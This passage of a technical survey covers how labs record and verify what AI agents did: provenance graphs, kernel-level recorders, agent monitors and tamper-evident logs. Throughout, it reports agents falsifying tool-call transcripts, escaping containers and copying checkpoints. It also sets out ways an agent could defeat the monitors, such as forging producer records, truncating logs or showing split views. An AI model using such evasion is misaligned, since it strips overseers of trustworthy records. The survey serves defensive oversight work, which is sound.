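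The edges have plain names too. In run 101, the evaluation *used* Alder's weights and *wasAssociatedWith* the AI agent that ran it, and the results file *wasGeneratedBy* the evaluation.

These edges carry less information than a polynomial. If an activity used ten files and generated one, the graph doesn't show whether the output needed all ten. But PROV doesn't require anyone to know what happened inside the activity, so it works for any program.

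In their version of PROV for AI agents, Wang and colleagues allow each artifact at most one producer within a run. An artifact that existed before the run has no producer and carries a mark of external origin. It follows that every artifact created during the run should have exactly one recorded producer, and every recorded write should have an artifact. If a lab has an inventory of its storage, it can find the exceptions by subtraction:

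- **Unexplained effects:** artifacts now in storage, minus those there at the start, minus those with a recorded producer.
- **Unsupported entries:** artifacts with a recorded producer, minus those now in storage, minus those that a later recorded step deleted or replaced.

A changed file or an exact copy in a new place has to count as a new artifact, which the lab can ensure by identifying each artifact by its location and fingerprint together. The inventory has to come from the storage service, because a list taken from the transcript would only test whether the transcript is internally consistent. Timestamps also help, because an artifact should date from the end of the activity that produced it, and no activity can use an artifact before it exists.

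Because these checks use subtraction, an agent can silence an alarm by adding a row that names a false producer. A lab therefore has to protect its list of producers against additions as well as deletions. The query about Alder didn't have this weakness, because adding rows to Runs or Checkpoints could only add results. Under Cui, Widom and Wiener's definition, the lineage of a row that survives a subtraction includes the whole subtracted table, since the row is there only because nothing in that table matched it. The original semiring algebra leaves subtraction out, and *ProvSQL* needs extra structure to support it.

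### Applying the check to the copied checkpoint

In the earlier checkpoint-copy example, shared storage held one checkpoint at the start of the run. At the end it held that checkpoint, a results file and a second copy of the weights. The transcript contains a producer for the results file, the command that saved it, but none for the copy, so the copy is an unexplained effect. The results file is at the location recorded in the transcript, so there is no unsupported entry, at least in storage.

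The lab can recover part of the missing provenance from the copy. If the copy's fingerprint matches the original's, its weights almost certainly came from the original. The lab can then add an unknown activity to the graph, record that it used the original and generated the copy, and fill in its time and account from the storage log. The lab still doesn't know which program made the copy or who was responsible.

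The activity that produced the copy may be missing from the transcript, perhaps because someone deleted the copy command. Or the transcript may include the activity but not its link to the copy, which could happen if the evaluation script routinely caches the weights. The lab can test the second explanation by running its own version of the script in a clean container. If that run also writes a copy to the same directory, the script plausibly made the original copy, and the lab can add the link. If it doesn't, the lab should look for a missing command or a changed script.

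### Prompts, tool calls and memory

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover what an AI agent does. Tool executions and model calls are activities. A model call uses a prompt and generates a response, which the graph attributes to the agent. The call is also linked to the model's name, provider and settings. If a tool relied on the response, another edge connects the tool execution to that call. The same graph includes ordinary computing tasks and the machine each one ran on.

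The example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a model chooses the settings for each layer from simulation scores. Each decision feeds into the next, so one error can spread through the whole print. An engineer can use the graph to trace a bad layer back to the prompt behind it. The example was partly a plan, because the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

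The software records only what developers set it up to record. They mark each tool in the code so that the software captures its inputs and outputs, and they wrap the model to capture prompts and responses. If a tool runs a shell command, the software records the command and the text it returned. Any file the command wrote gets no node unless something else records it.

Flowcept, the underlying system, can also collect events from file systems and object stores, which could fill that gap. It merges everything into one central database, which makes queries easier, but an agent with write access to the database could change both sides of a comparison. To catch tampering, a lab should also keep the original streams separately.

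Wang and colleagues define execution provenance as a structured, typed representation of an agent's run. Its nodes are artifacts (such as prompts, tool outputs and memory items) and occurrences (such as tool calls and reasoning steps). Many logs put a call and its result in one entry, which becomes two nodes joined by a *generate* edge. The producer check needs this split because the call or the result can be missing without the other.

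The survey separates what influenced a result from what supports it. *Use* means only that the harness supplied an artifact to a step, which a log can show directly. *Depend-on* means the step would have gone differently without the artifact, which someone has to establish by other means, such as rerunning the step without it. *Support* means an artifact's content justifies a claim, which a reader can judge from the content alone.

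Suppose an agent reads a note in its memory that the robotics team is in a hurry, then skips Cedar's evaluation and reports that Cedar passed. The note influenced the report but doesn't support it. Conversely, r1 supports the claim that Alder passed even if the agent never read that row.

The survey uses "evidence tracing" to mean a view of a run that keeps support and closely related links but leaves out causes and procedure. Very different runs can look identical in this view. Even if the transcript had recorded the copying of the checkpoint, the view could omit it, because no claim in the agent's report depends on the copy. A lab that checks only whether an agent's answers are well supported could miss the copy.

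Memory makes provenance harder because an agent may write a note in one run and act on it weeks later. The survey recommends storing each memory item with its source, author, time and history of changes, so that someone who finds a false item can find what relied on it. This resembles setting a row to 0 but is less precise, because following the *use* and *generate* edges finds everything the note might have affected, including results that would have been the same without it. If the memory store doesn't keep old versions, an agent that overwrites a note destroys the earlier text. None of the memory systems in the survey fully supports checking an item against the evidence for it.

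### A dishonest recorder and an open set of commands

Classical provenance assumes that whoever records the data is honest. Cheney and colleagues note that people used to trust databases because trustworthy staff controlled them centrally, but that this was no longer a safe assumption for online data. An agent that can write to its own records breaks the assumption. If it adds a false row r5 to Runs, showing a pass for Cedar, then Cedar enters the result with the polynomial r5·c3. The polynomial correctly shows that Cedar's place in the result depends on r5, but it doesn't show that r5 is false.

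Some databases store provenance alongside their results, while others compute it on request from the source tables and the query. An agent with write access to the results could alter stored provenance. Recomputing it avoids this but fails if the agent has deleted the source rows. A lab that does both can compare the two versions if it keeps a copy of the source tables that the agent can't access.

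Classical provenance also assumes a closed set of operations with known effects. Even within databases, new operations have needed new theory. For example, *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) extended the semiring model to cover calculations over groups of rows, such as totals. A shell command can run any program, including one the agent has just written, and there is no general rule for deriving the provenance polynomial of its output. The operating system can record which files a program read and wrote, but not how the program combined the data it read.

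Systems designed for AI agents still need an honest recorder. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signing or other tamper protection in the published descriptions of the provenance and observability systems they compared, including PROV-AGENT. Signing would not expose a row like r5 anyway, because r5 was false from the start.

The producer check doesn't need a closed set of operations, because it only matters that a file appeared, not how the program made it. It also catches some dishonest transcripts. If the agent deletes the copy command from its transcript, the copy is still in the storage service's inventory, so the deletion triggers the alarm. The agent could avoid the alarm by inventing a producer if the lab looked only at the transcript. But if a script had really cached the weights, a process on some machine would have read the original and written the copy at the recorded time,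 so the agent would also have to falsify any separate records of those events.

The check can't detect actions that leave no artifact in the inventoried storage. Reading a checkpoint adds nothing to storage, and sending weights directly to an outside server creates a file only on that server, which the inventory doesn't cover. The check also misses a file that an agent creates and deletes between two inventories, unless the service logs every write.

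The algebra is also still useful, because the lab's queries over its logs are a closed set even though the agent's commands are not. Suppose an investigator accepts that an evaluation took place if either the transcript has an entry for it (t), or the cluster has a job record (j) and the storage log has a matching results file (s). The polynomial for that conclusion is t + j·s. Setting t to 0 leaves j·s, so the conclusion stands without the agent's transcript. If the agent also controlled the machine that held the job record, j becomes 0 too, which makes the whole polynomial 0 and leaves the conclusion without support.

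The producer check, by contrast, raises an alarm when a file is in storage but no trusted record names its producer. If the lab distrusts the whole transcript, every file the agent wrote triggers the alarm, including the results file the lab asked for. To distinguish the copied checkpoint from ordinary output, the lab needs a record of producers that the agent could not have written.

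## How can the operating system record what an agent did?

The kernel of the machine that runs the agent's commands can log each system call and the process that made it. If the agent runs a script, the transcript contains only the command and the text the script printed, but a kernel log can list every program the script started and every file those programs opened.

In *Backtracking Intrusions*, King and Chen compared the levels at which a defender could log an attack. Application logs are the easiest to read, but they leave out the attacker's own programs, and an attacker with administrator rights can switch them off. Encryption can make network logs useless. A log of every machine instruction would be complete but very hard for a person to follow. They chose system calls as a compromise, because system-call logs are harder to suppress than application logs and still refer to things an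 administrator recognises, such as files and programs.

### From BackTracker to CamFlow

BackTracker, which King and Chen first presented in 2003, starts from something suspicious, such as an altered file, and works back through the log to whatever could have caused it. They tested it on a machine they had left open to attack. One day's log held 155,344 processes, files and file names. Tracing back from an altered login program reduced these to 5,281, and filtering out known sources of noise reduced them to 24. The remaining graph showed that an intruder had come in through the web server and left a file behind. One of the researchers had later run that file out of curiosity, which replaced the login program. On a machine they deliberately kept busy, logging added 9% to the running time and produced 1.2 GB of compressed log a day.

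BackTracker left a raw log for someone to search after an attack. *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) describes PASS, which turns system calls into provenance as they happen and stores it alongside the files. If a user sorts file a and saves the result as file b, b's provenance includes the sorting program, its arguments, the kernel version and a reference to a. The user can later ask for a script that recreates b. Building the Linux kernel under PASS took 10.5% longer and used 11% more disk space. The prototype had no security because its first users didn't need any.

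*Hi-Fi* (Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2012) collected provenance through Linux Security Modules, kernel hooks where a security program can allow or refuse an operation. *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel* (Bates, Tian and colleagues, 2015) introduced Linux Provenance Modules (LPM), designed to withstand an intruder who deletes records, inserts false ones or looks for operations that the recorder misses. LPM has more than 170 hooks, each directly after the matching access check. If it can't record an operation, the kernel refuses the operation, so an intruder who overloads the recorder stops the machine instead of creating a gap in the record. A security chip stores fingerprints of the software loaded at startup, so another computer can check that the recorder was present. LPM increased the time to build a kernel by 2.7% and the time to run a mail server simulation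 by 7.5%.

LPM doesn't record failed attempts because its hooks come after the access checks. A lab that wants to know which files an agent tried and failed to open also needs the access-control log.

*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) introduced CamFlow to solve the maintenance problems of earlier systems. PASS had changed 87 existing kernel files and LPM 74, and neither team ever moved its code to a newer kernel. CamFlow changed only nine, and its developers needed only a few hours to port it across several kernel releases. It added 2% to the time needed to build a kernel, but reduced the speed of one operation on Redis, an in-memory database, by 22%.

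CamFlow also lets users choose what to record, which saves space but makes the record incomplete. A lab needs to record every flow of information into a file to establish where it came from, and every flow out of the file to establish where it went. For model weights, a lab would want the flows out of each checkpoint, plus the flows into any file that the lab can't explain.

Even an unfiltered record may have gaps. Bates and colleagues argued that LPM's record was complete because other researchers had verified that the security hooks cover every sensitive operation. But Pasquier and colleagues cite later work that found the hooks miss some information flows, because they were designed for access control. Newer versions of CamFlow include a patch for this.

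### Tracing the copied checkpoint

Suppose shared storage appears on the agent's machine as an ordinary directory, so programs read and write it through the kernel. A much simplified log of the evaluation run might contain ten events. "Helper" is a program the transcript doesn't mention.

| Time | Event in the kernel's log | Edge in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's shell starts the package installer | shell → installer |
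| 2 | The installer writes a library | installer → library |
| 3 | The shell starts the test runner | shell → test runner |
| 4 | The test runner reads the library | library → test runner |
| 5 | The test runner reads the checkpoint | checkpoint → test runner |
| 6 | The shell starts the helper | shell → helper |
| 7 | The helper reads the checkpoint | checkpoint → helper |
| 8 | The helper writes the second copy of the weights | helper → copy |
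| 9 | The test runner writes the results file | test runner → results file |
| 10 | The shell reads the results file | results file → shell |

The recorder builds the provenance graph by adding a node for each process and file, and an edge from whatever had an effect to whatever it affected. PROV, the standard described earlier, points these edges the other way.

The last event closes a loop. The shell started the test runner, the test runner wrote the results, and the shell then read them. Without correction, the graph would imply that the shell's first action depended on results that didn't exist yet. CamFlow avoids this by giving a process or file a new version whenever information flows into it, so the shell before time 10 and the shell after it are separate nodes. PASS instead merges the processes in a loop into one node, because creating a new version for every write would have added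 too much overhead. The PASS developers found that merging caused more errors than any other part of the system.

An investigator using King and Chen's method traces backward from the copy by reading the log from the end, starting with a graph that contains only the copy.

1. The events at times 10 and 9 affect the shell and the results file. Neither is in the graph yet, so the investigator skips them.
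2. The event at time 8 affects the copy, so the helper joins the graph with a time limit of 8. Only things that reached the helper before then could have influenced the copy.
3. The event at time 7 adds the checkpoint, and the event at time 6 adds the shell, with a limit of 6.
4. The five earliest events affect only the test runner, the library and the installer, so the investigator skips these too.

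That leaves three of the ten events: the shell started the helper, the helper read the checkpoint, and the helper wrote the copy. The shell read the results file only after starting the helper, so the results are not part of the copy's history.

This narrows down the explanations the transcript left open. If the evaluation script had cached the weights, the test runner or a process it started would have written the copy. Here the shell started the helper directly, which suggests that the shell received a command that is missing from the transcript or recorded there as something else. If no process on this machine had written the copy, the lab would look at other machines and at anyone else who held the credential. The kernel's log can't show whether the harness crashed before writing the transcript entry or someone deleted the entry afterwards.

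A forward trace from the agent's shell reads the log from the start and collects everything the shell affected, directly or indirectly. It finds the installer, the library, the test runner, the helper, the copy and the results file. This is the list of producers the lab needed, and the agent can't edit it with its job's permissions. The lab can cross off everything the transcript accounts for, which leaves the helper and the copy.

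Tracing forward from the checkpoint instead gives a less useful answer. The test runner read the weights, so the results file counts as derived from them. The shell reads the results at time 10, so the shell and everything it does afterwards also count as derived from the weights.

### Dependency explosion

A kernel log doesn't show how a process combined the data it read, so the cautious assumption is that each output depends on everything the process had read until then. This does little harm for a program that runs for a second, but a shell or a harness may run for days. Eventually all its outputs seem to depend on all its inputs, a problem called dependency explosion.

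The operating system's record can include irrelevant or false dependencies even when there is no intruder. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues were baffled to find the program that attaches disks among the ancestors of a simple sorted file. It was there because a standard library had read a system file that the program maintains. Bates and colleagues give the example of an image converter that reads two pictures and writes a new version of each. The kernel has to assume that both outputs came from both inputs, so two of the four dependencies it records are false.

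An intruder can also deliberately make innocent files and programs look suspicious. King and Chen expected this to affect forward tracing most, since an intruder who touches every file on a machine makes them all look contaminated. Backward tracing is less vulnerable, but an intruder can still implicate innocent programs by reading files they wrote. A coding agent might do either without bad intent, for instance by searching a whole directory tree for a function name.

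The oldest remedy is filtering. King and Chen hid files that programs only read during the period under study, which reduced the 5,281 objects in their example to 575. This filter is fairly safe, because such files can't have carried anything from the attacker in that period. They also ignored four files that nearly every login session reads or writes. This is riskier, because the attack could have passed through one of those files, and an agent that knew the list could deliberately use them to avoid being traced.

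Programs can also report their own dependencies. Bates and colleagues changed the image converter to report to LPM which input produced which output. LPM accepts a report only if the program's fingerprint matches a known version. This check doesn't help if someone takes over the program after it starts. The bigger problem for a lab is that someone must modify every program, and agents constantly write new ones.

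### The semantic gap

The trace shows that the helper read the checkpoint and wrote the copy. It would look the same whether the helper was making a backup, filling a cache or preparing to steal the checkpoint. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the distance between an agent's high-level intent and its low-level actions the "semantic gap".

A lab can often detect tampering without closing this gap, because it only needs to establish what ran. In one of the falsified tool calls at OpenAI, the transcript shows a command to print a word and then wait. A shell normally starts a separate program to wait, so a kernel log with no record of that program would have contradicted the transcript. Intent matters more afterwards, when the lab has to decide whether an unexplained copy was a mistake.

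CamFlow can attach a program's own log entries to the process that wrote them, so an investigator can read the harness's description of a step next to the system calls that followed. However, the entries are no more reliable than the program that wrote them. AgentSight instead uses eBPF to get its account of intent from the model's traffic.

eBPF is a way to run small programs inside the Linux kernel without changing the kernel's own code. Before the kernel loads one, a verifier checks that the program will finish and will use memory only in permitted ways, and it rejects any program for which it can't establish this. The kernel then runs the program whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process starting or a file being written. The program can keep small tables, called maps, from one event to the next, and it can pass records to ordinary software outside the kernel. This largely removes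 the maintenance burden that finished off PASS and LPM. The verifier protects the kernel from a badly written monitor, but it doesn't protect the monitor from an agent that has gained administrator rights.

### AgentSight: matching replies to actions

An agent's traffic with its model is normally encrypted on the network. eBPF programs can also attach to functions in ordinary software, so AgentSight attaches them to the encryption library to copy outgoing text before it is encrypted and incoming text after it is decrypted. Other eBPF programs record new processes, opened files and network connections.

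AgentSight then links each model reply to the events it probably caused, using three clues:

- **Process lineage:** the event came from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
- **Timing:** the event followed within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply.
- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

In the checkpoint example, a reply that asked for the copy would probably match on all three. This would hold even if the harness had left the reply out of the transcript, because AgentSight records the traffic separately. But AgentSight has to run on a machine that handles both the traffic and the commands. If a lab runs the harness on a separate machine, which protects the transcript, the machine that runs the commands never handles the model's replies, so the lab would need a recorder on each machine and a way to join their records.

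A second language model reads the linked events and reports anything suspicious. In the main case study, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task. The other two case studies concerned an agent that kept repeating a failed search and six agents that interfered with each other.

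Zheng and colleagues report no rates of missed attacks or false alarms. Their second model adds cost and delay, and an agent could fool it by giving a plausible reason for a harmful command. Language models missed the falsified tool calls at OpenAI when they first searched the transcripts, so a lab shouldn't rely on this step alone.

### Agent-Warden: following an agent's files

An agent's action can have effects long after the agent has stopped. If it writes a file that some unrelated program reads an hour later, that program is outside the agent's process tree and well outside AgentSight's time window. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, follow such effects by marking processes and files. A mark means only that the agent may have influenced the thing that carries it. There are four rules:

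1. A new process inherits its parent's mark, and keeps it when it switches to another program.
2. When a marked process writes to a file, the file becomes marked.
3. When a process reads a marked file, the process becomes marked.
4. When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

If 1 means marked and 0 means unmarked, every rule is the same calculation. When an event lets u affect v, the new value of v is (v OR u). No later event in this model clears a mark. In the checkpoint example, the shell starts at 1, so the copy becomes 1 at time 8. The original checkpoint stays at 0 because nothing wrote to it.

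The fourth rule is a deliberate overestimate. It keeps track of processes that do one thing and quickly exit, but it also marks parent processes that ignored the child's output. Combined with the third rule, it could mark a large part of a busy machine.

Cui and colleagues tested a scripted scenario in which an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it. An independent monitoring script then started a small program that read the file. The mark passed from the file to the program, then to the monitoring script when the program ended, and finally to that script's own log. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent's software reports about itself, lost track of the chain at the file. Agent-Warden found the whole chain in all 120 runs, which covered two kinds of processor and two ways of storing the marks. But Cui and colleagues had worked out the expected graph in advance, so the test shows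 that the rules work as intended but gives little evidence of how often they would mislead an investigator in ordinary use.

In another part of the test, a program read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended, and Agent-Warden still linked the read to the agent. It may fail after longer delays, because the marks on files are lost when the machine restarts, or when it runs short of memory and the kernel discards its working data about a file. Agent-Warden also misses network connections, pipes between programs, files that a program maps into its memory, and background reads and writes made with a newer Linux method.

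### AgentLoupe: one label for each prompt

A mark connects a file to an agent but not to anything the agent was told or decided. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the mark with a numbered label that the kernel assigns when it detects a new prompt on its way to the model. Processes, files and network sockets then carry the label, so software can link each later event to the prompt behind it without guessing from timing.

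Fresh labels also limit dependency explosion. When an agent reads a file with an old label and then receives a new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe gives the new work its own label and records a link to the old one. An investigator can follow that link, but the two pieces of work stay separate. AgentLoupe also blocks an older label from replacing a newer one, and records the attempt.

Bao and colleagues tried AgentLoupe on two cases, both with Claude Code. In the first, an agent installed a scheduled job that opened a connection to an attacker's address. The system's scheduler ran the job later, outside the agent's process tree, but the label on the script connected the job to the original request. In the second, an agent planted an instruction in a file that agents read at startup, and an agent in a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

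In the first case, the labels were coarser than the design suggests. The agent exchanged messages with the model five times, and all five exchanges got the same label, presumably because follow-up calls within a task don't count as new prompts. The label was enough to identify the task, but someone would still have to read the messages to find the reply that caused the job.

Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would have missed both connections. They didn't run it on either case, but their argument is convincing given how AgentSight selects events. They also acknowledge that they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe's labels spread too far or fail to spread.

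| System | What it connects | Tests of tracing or detection | Added running time | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Model replies and events in the agent's process tree | Three case studies | 0.4–4.9% | Delayed effects and unrelated processes |
| Agent-Warden | Processes and files | One scripted scenario, 120 runs | 0.2–3.5% | Prompts, network traffic and memory-mapped files; marks lost at restart |
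| AgentLoupe | Prompts, processes, files and sockets | Two case studies | 4.5–8.0% | Unknown rates of missed and false links |

The overheads are probably too low to stop a lab from using any of these systems. The exact figures are less reliable, because Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times and Bao and colleagues five, and the model's response time varies from run to run. Agent-Warden's lowest overhead, 0.2%, has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. A more serious weakness is that no agent in these tests tried to disable or mislead the recorder, so the tests show only that the systems can follow an agent that isn't resisting them.

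### Where the kernel's record stops

All these recorders rely on a kernel that the agent doesn't control. Containers on a machine share its kernel, so a recorder in the kernel is outside the agent's container. But if an agent escapes its container, as agents at OpenAI did, and gains administrator rights on the machine, it can usually stop the recorder or change what it reports.

King and Chen ran their test machine as a virtual machine and kept the log outside it, where an intruder couldn't delete entries. They point out that an intruder who controls the virtual machine's kernel can still change what system calls mean, so that an intact log no longer describes what happened. LPM's security chip can show that a machine started with the right kernel, but not that the kernel has stayed intact since. Bates and colleagues rely on a strict access policy to protect the kernel after startup. Entries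 already sent off the machine would survive a takeover if the lab stores them in a way that exposes later changes, and a sudden stop in new entries is itself a reason to investigate.

Some of an agent's activity never passes through the machine's kernel. King and Chen describe an intruder who steals a password, remembers it and logs in with it later. Their system, BackTracker, can trace the damage to the later login but can't connect that login to the theft, because the link was in the intruder's memory. Something similar happens at every step an agent takes, because what it reads goes back to the model, which generates the next command. If an agent reads a credential in one container and uses it in another, the read and the use may be connected only in the model's context.

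The operating system also can't record work done on other machines. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues call the history of data from outside the system "opaque". If an agent submits a job to the cluster, the kernel on the agent's machine can log the connection to the scheduler but nothing that the job does. The checkpoint copy could also be missing from the log, because many storage services can duplicate a file internally in response to a short request. The helper would then neither read the checkpoint nor write the copy, and the log would contain only its connection to the storage service.

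A lab can extend the record by running a recorder on both machines. CamFlow uses addresses and sequence numbers to match the packets one machine sends with those the other receives. LPM can also sign each packet so that the receiving machine can verify its origin. In Bates and colleagues' test, signing every packet cut network speed from 4,490 to 482 megabits per second, and signing only every tenth packet brought it back to about 1,600. Few labs would accept such a slowdown on the network that carries their checkpoints.

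Neither method works if the other machine belongs to someone else. If an agent sends weights to an outside server, the kernel's log of the transfer shows only which process sent the data, the address it went to and how much was sent. An agent that has taken over the kernel can leave out those details too. Only a sensor elsewhere on the network would then have a record of the transfer.

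## How can a log be kept so that later changes show?

An agent that gains administrator rights on a machine can edit log entries the machine wrote hours earlier. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable but doesn't necessarily prevent them.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the fingerprint before it. If m(i) is the i-th entry and H is a cryptographic hash function, then

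h(i) = H(h(i−1), m(i))

starting from a fixed value h(0). The last fingerprint, called the head, therefore depends on every entry in the log.

Suppose the transcript of the checkpoint run did record the copy, and an intruder later replaces that entry with a harmless one. To keep the arithmetic visible, give each entry a number, and let H(a, b) be the remainder after dividing 31a + b by 97, with h(0) = 0. (A real hash function gives much longer fingerprints and, unlike this toy, is infeasible to cheat.)

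| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Install packages | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2. Load the checkpoint | 20 | 66 | 66 |
| 3. Copy the checkpoint, replaced by "run tests" | 37, replaced by 58 | 46 | 67 |
| 4. Save the results | 80 | 51 | 23 |

If the intruder changes only the text of entry 3, the log still holds the fingerprint 46, and anyone who recomputes it gets 67. If the intruder also corrects that fingerprint, the mismatch moves to entry 4.

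But an intruder who can write to the whole log can recompute every fingerprint from entry 3 onwards. The resulting chain (14, 66, 67, 23) is valid, so only someone who kept the old head (51) outside the log can tell that the history has changed.

Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because the intruder doesn't have to recompute anything. If entries 3 and 4 are deleted, the remaining chain, 14 and 66, is still valid. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens AI agents' genome designs for biological risks, therefore lets its verifier check the log against a head and an entry count kept elsewhere. But in the current release, one administrator controls both the log and the verifier, and could rewrite the log undetected.

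A secret key makes recomputing harder when the log uses message authentication codes, which are tags that only someone with the key can compute. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain of ten entries against five kinds of edit, such as deleting a middle entry or forging one and adjusting the next to match. The chain detected all 500 edits, as expected, because the simulated attacker didn't have the key. The test didn't include deleting entries from the end of the log, which an attacker can do without the key. An agent with administrator rights on the logging machine could often read the key too, and the chain would then no longer protect the log.

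A hash-chained log can still follow rules for deleting old data. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a gateway that checks agents' permissions from a separate machine, erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their rows, so the chain can still be verified.

### Erasing old keys

Forward security protects earlier entries even if an intruder steals the current key. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee first defined this property for audit logs in 1997, and Schneier and Kelsey's 1999 scheme uses the same idea. The logging machine and a trusted verifier start with a shared key, K(1). The machine tags the first entry with K(1), computes K(2) from it with a function that nobody can feasibly reverse, and erases K(1). It repeats these steps for each later entry, using the newest key.

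Suppose an agent gains administrator rights just after the third entry. It finds K(4) and can compute every later key, so it can forge anything from the fourth entry on. But it can't compute K(3) from K(4), so it can't produce a valid tag for an altered third entry. The verifier has K(1) and can recompute all the keys to check the log.

Anyone who has K(1) can also forge the whole log, so the verifier must be trustworthy. Digital signatures with changing private keys avoid this, because anyone can check them with a public key, but they are slow. A computer can make hundreds of thousands of system calls a second, while one such scheme could sign at most 31 events a second on the machine used in *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020).

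An intruder can still delete the end of a forward-secure log without being detected in some cases. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, point out that an earlier system, KennyLoggings, stores its tags unencrypted beside the entries, so an intruder can delete the latest entries and restore an older tag. Their system, Nitro, keeps one running tag in memory that covers all entries so far, and encrypts the copies it occasionally saves to disk. These copies also help a verifier find which part of the log changed.

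Nitro's developers also found that existing loggers lost 31% to 98% of their entries under heavy load, while Nitro lost almost none. If a logger drops entries before tagging them, the remaining log can still pass verification. A lab should test its logger at full load before it treats a missing entry as evidence that nothing happened. An agent can accidentally create heavy load, as the agents at OpenAI did when they overloaded the package mirror.

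### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a long hash chain against the head, a verifier has to process every later entry. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses a Merkle tree instead. The fingerprints of the entries form the bottom row of the tree. Hashing them in pairs gives a row half as long, and repeating this until one fingerprint remains gives the root, which depends on every entry.

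An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. To prove that a log of eight entries contains entry 3, the log's operator supplies three fingerprints: one for entry 4, one for the pair 1–2 and one for the group 5–8. The verifier combines them with entry 3, level by level, and checks that the result matches the root. The proof needs one fingerprint per level, and doubling the log adds only one level, so a proof in a log of a million entries needs about 20. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a 3 KB proof, whereas a hash chain might need 800 MB.

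A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still begins with the same entries as an older one. Suppose an auditor kept the root from when the log had three entries, and the log now has seven. The operator supplies fingerprints for the pair 1–2, entry 3, entry 4, the pair 5–6 and entry 7. The auditor can recompute the old root from the fingerprints for 1–2 and 3, treating the later positions as empty, and the new root from all five. If both roots match, the auditor knows that entries 1 to 3 are unchanged without having read them. These proofs are also logarithmic in size.

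Forward security assumes that the logging machine is honest until someone breaks in. Crosby and Wallach distrust the log's operator from the start, so somebody has to keep asking for proofs. The operator can change any entry it knows nobody will check without being caught. At least one auditor must be honest, and whoever submits an entry must immediately pass the resulting root to the auditors.

The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core. That is enough for the tool calls of several thousand agents if each makes one every few seconds, but far too slow for system calls. A lab could batch the system calls and add one fingerprint per batch to the tree.

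### Split views and witnesses

An operator that can't change a log's history unnoticed may still be able to show different histories to different readers, which is called a split view. For example, an agent that controls the log server could show the security team a tree without the copy command while showing an auditor the original. Each tree is consistent with its own earlier versions, so both readers' checks pass. The readers can detect the split view by comparing roots, because the operator can't produce a valid consistency proof between the two histories.

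Certificate Transparency applies this idea to the web. A certificate ties a website's name to a public key, so a wrongly issued certificate can let someone impersonate the site. Public logs list certificates so that site owners can look for any they didn't request. *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014) notes that these logs use Merkle trees like Crosby and Wallach's. Each log signs its roots, so anyone who obtains two contradictory signed roots can prove that the log showed different histories.

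Detecting a change this way depends on the same person seeing both roots. Independent parties called witnesses (unrelated to witnesses in database provenance) make this comparison routinely. Each witness remembers the last root it signed. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the proof is valid. Readers reject any root that has too few witness signatures.

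If a log has five witnesses and readers require three signatures, any two accepted roots share at least one witness, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. To maintain a split view, the operator would have to corrupt at least one witness into signing both histories. If readers required four signatures, the operator would have to corrupt at least three witnesses, but the log would be unusable whenever two were offline.

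A witness needs only the roots and proofs, not the entries, so a lab can use an outside witness without revealing its transcripts. But a witness protects only the entries covered by a root it has already signed. If it signs once an hour, an intruder may be able to rewrite up to an hour of the log unnoticed.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes using a blockchain as the outside record, because readers of an append-only log in the operator's trust domain still have to trust the operator. The argument is sound, but the outside record doesn't have to be a blockchain. Dai and colleagues, for example, had a public service timestamp the latest row of their hash-chained ledger.

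### Signed histories and write-once storage

All these logs record events in one place, whereas a signed provenance chain travels with a file that many people or programs may change. Ragib Hasan, Radu Sion and Marianne Winslett proposed such chains in 2009. Everyone who changes the file adds a signed record containing a description of what they did, a fingerprint of the new version and a link to the previous record. If a data-cleaning job, a training job and an evaluation agent each sign with their own key, the agent can't alter the training job's record without breaking that job's signature.

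Unlike a plain hash chain, these chains show who signed each record, but only if each key belongs to one signer. Whoever holds the file can still drop the newest records and sign a replacement, or strip off the whole history and present the file as new. To detect either change, a lab needs a copy of the latest records stored elsewhere.

Cryptography can show that log entries are missing but can't restore them. Write-once storage preserves entries because it accepts new data but blocks anyone from overwriting or deleting old data. Some drives enforce this in hardware. Storage software can enforce it too, but an intruder who controls that software or the underlying disks may be able to bypass it.

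*HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) describes three drawbacks of write-once drives. Someone has to replace them when they are full. Administrators can retrieve the log only through the machine's operating system, which an intruder may control. The drives are also slow. Storing 1 MB took 128 milliseconds on a write-once USB drive, compared with 5.9 milliseconds on the researchers' own device.

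### The interval before an entry is safe

Sending every entry to safe storage before the event it records can proceed would slow a busy machine too much. Most loggers therefore collect entries in memory and send them in batches, often tens of seconds apart. According to Ahmad and colleagues, an intruder can tamper with the waiting entries within a few hundred milliseconds. CUSTOS and HardLog shorten the time entries spend waiting in different ways.

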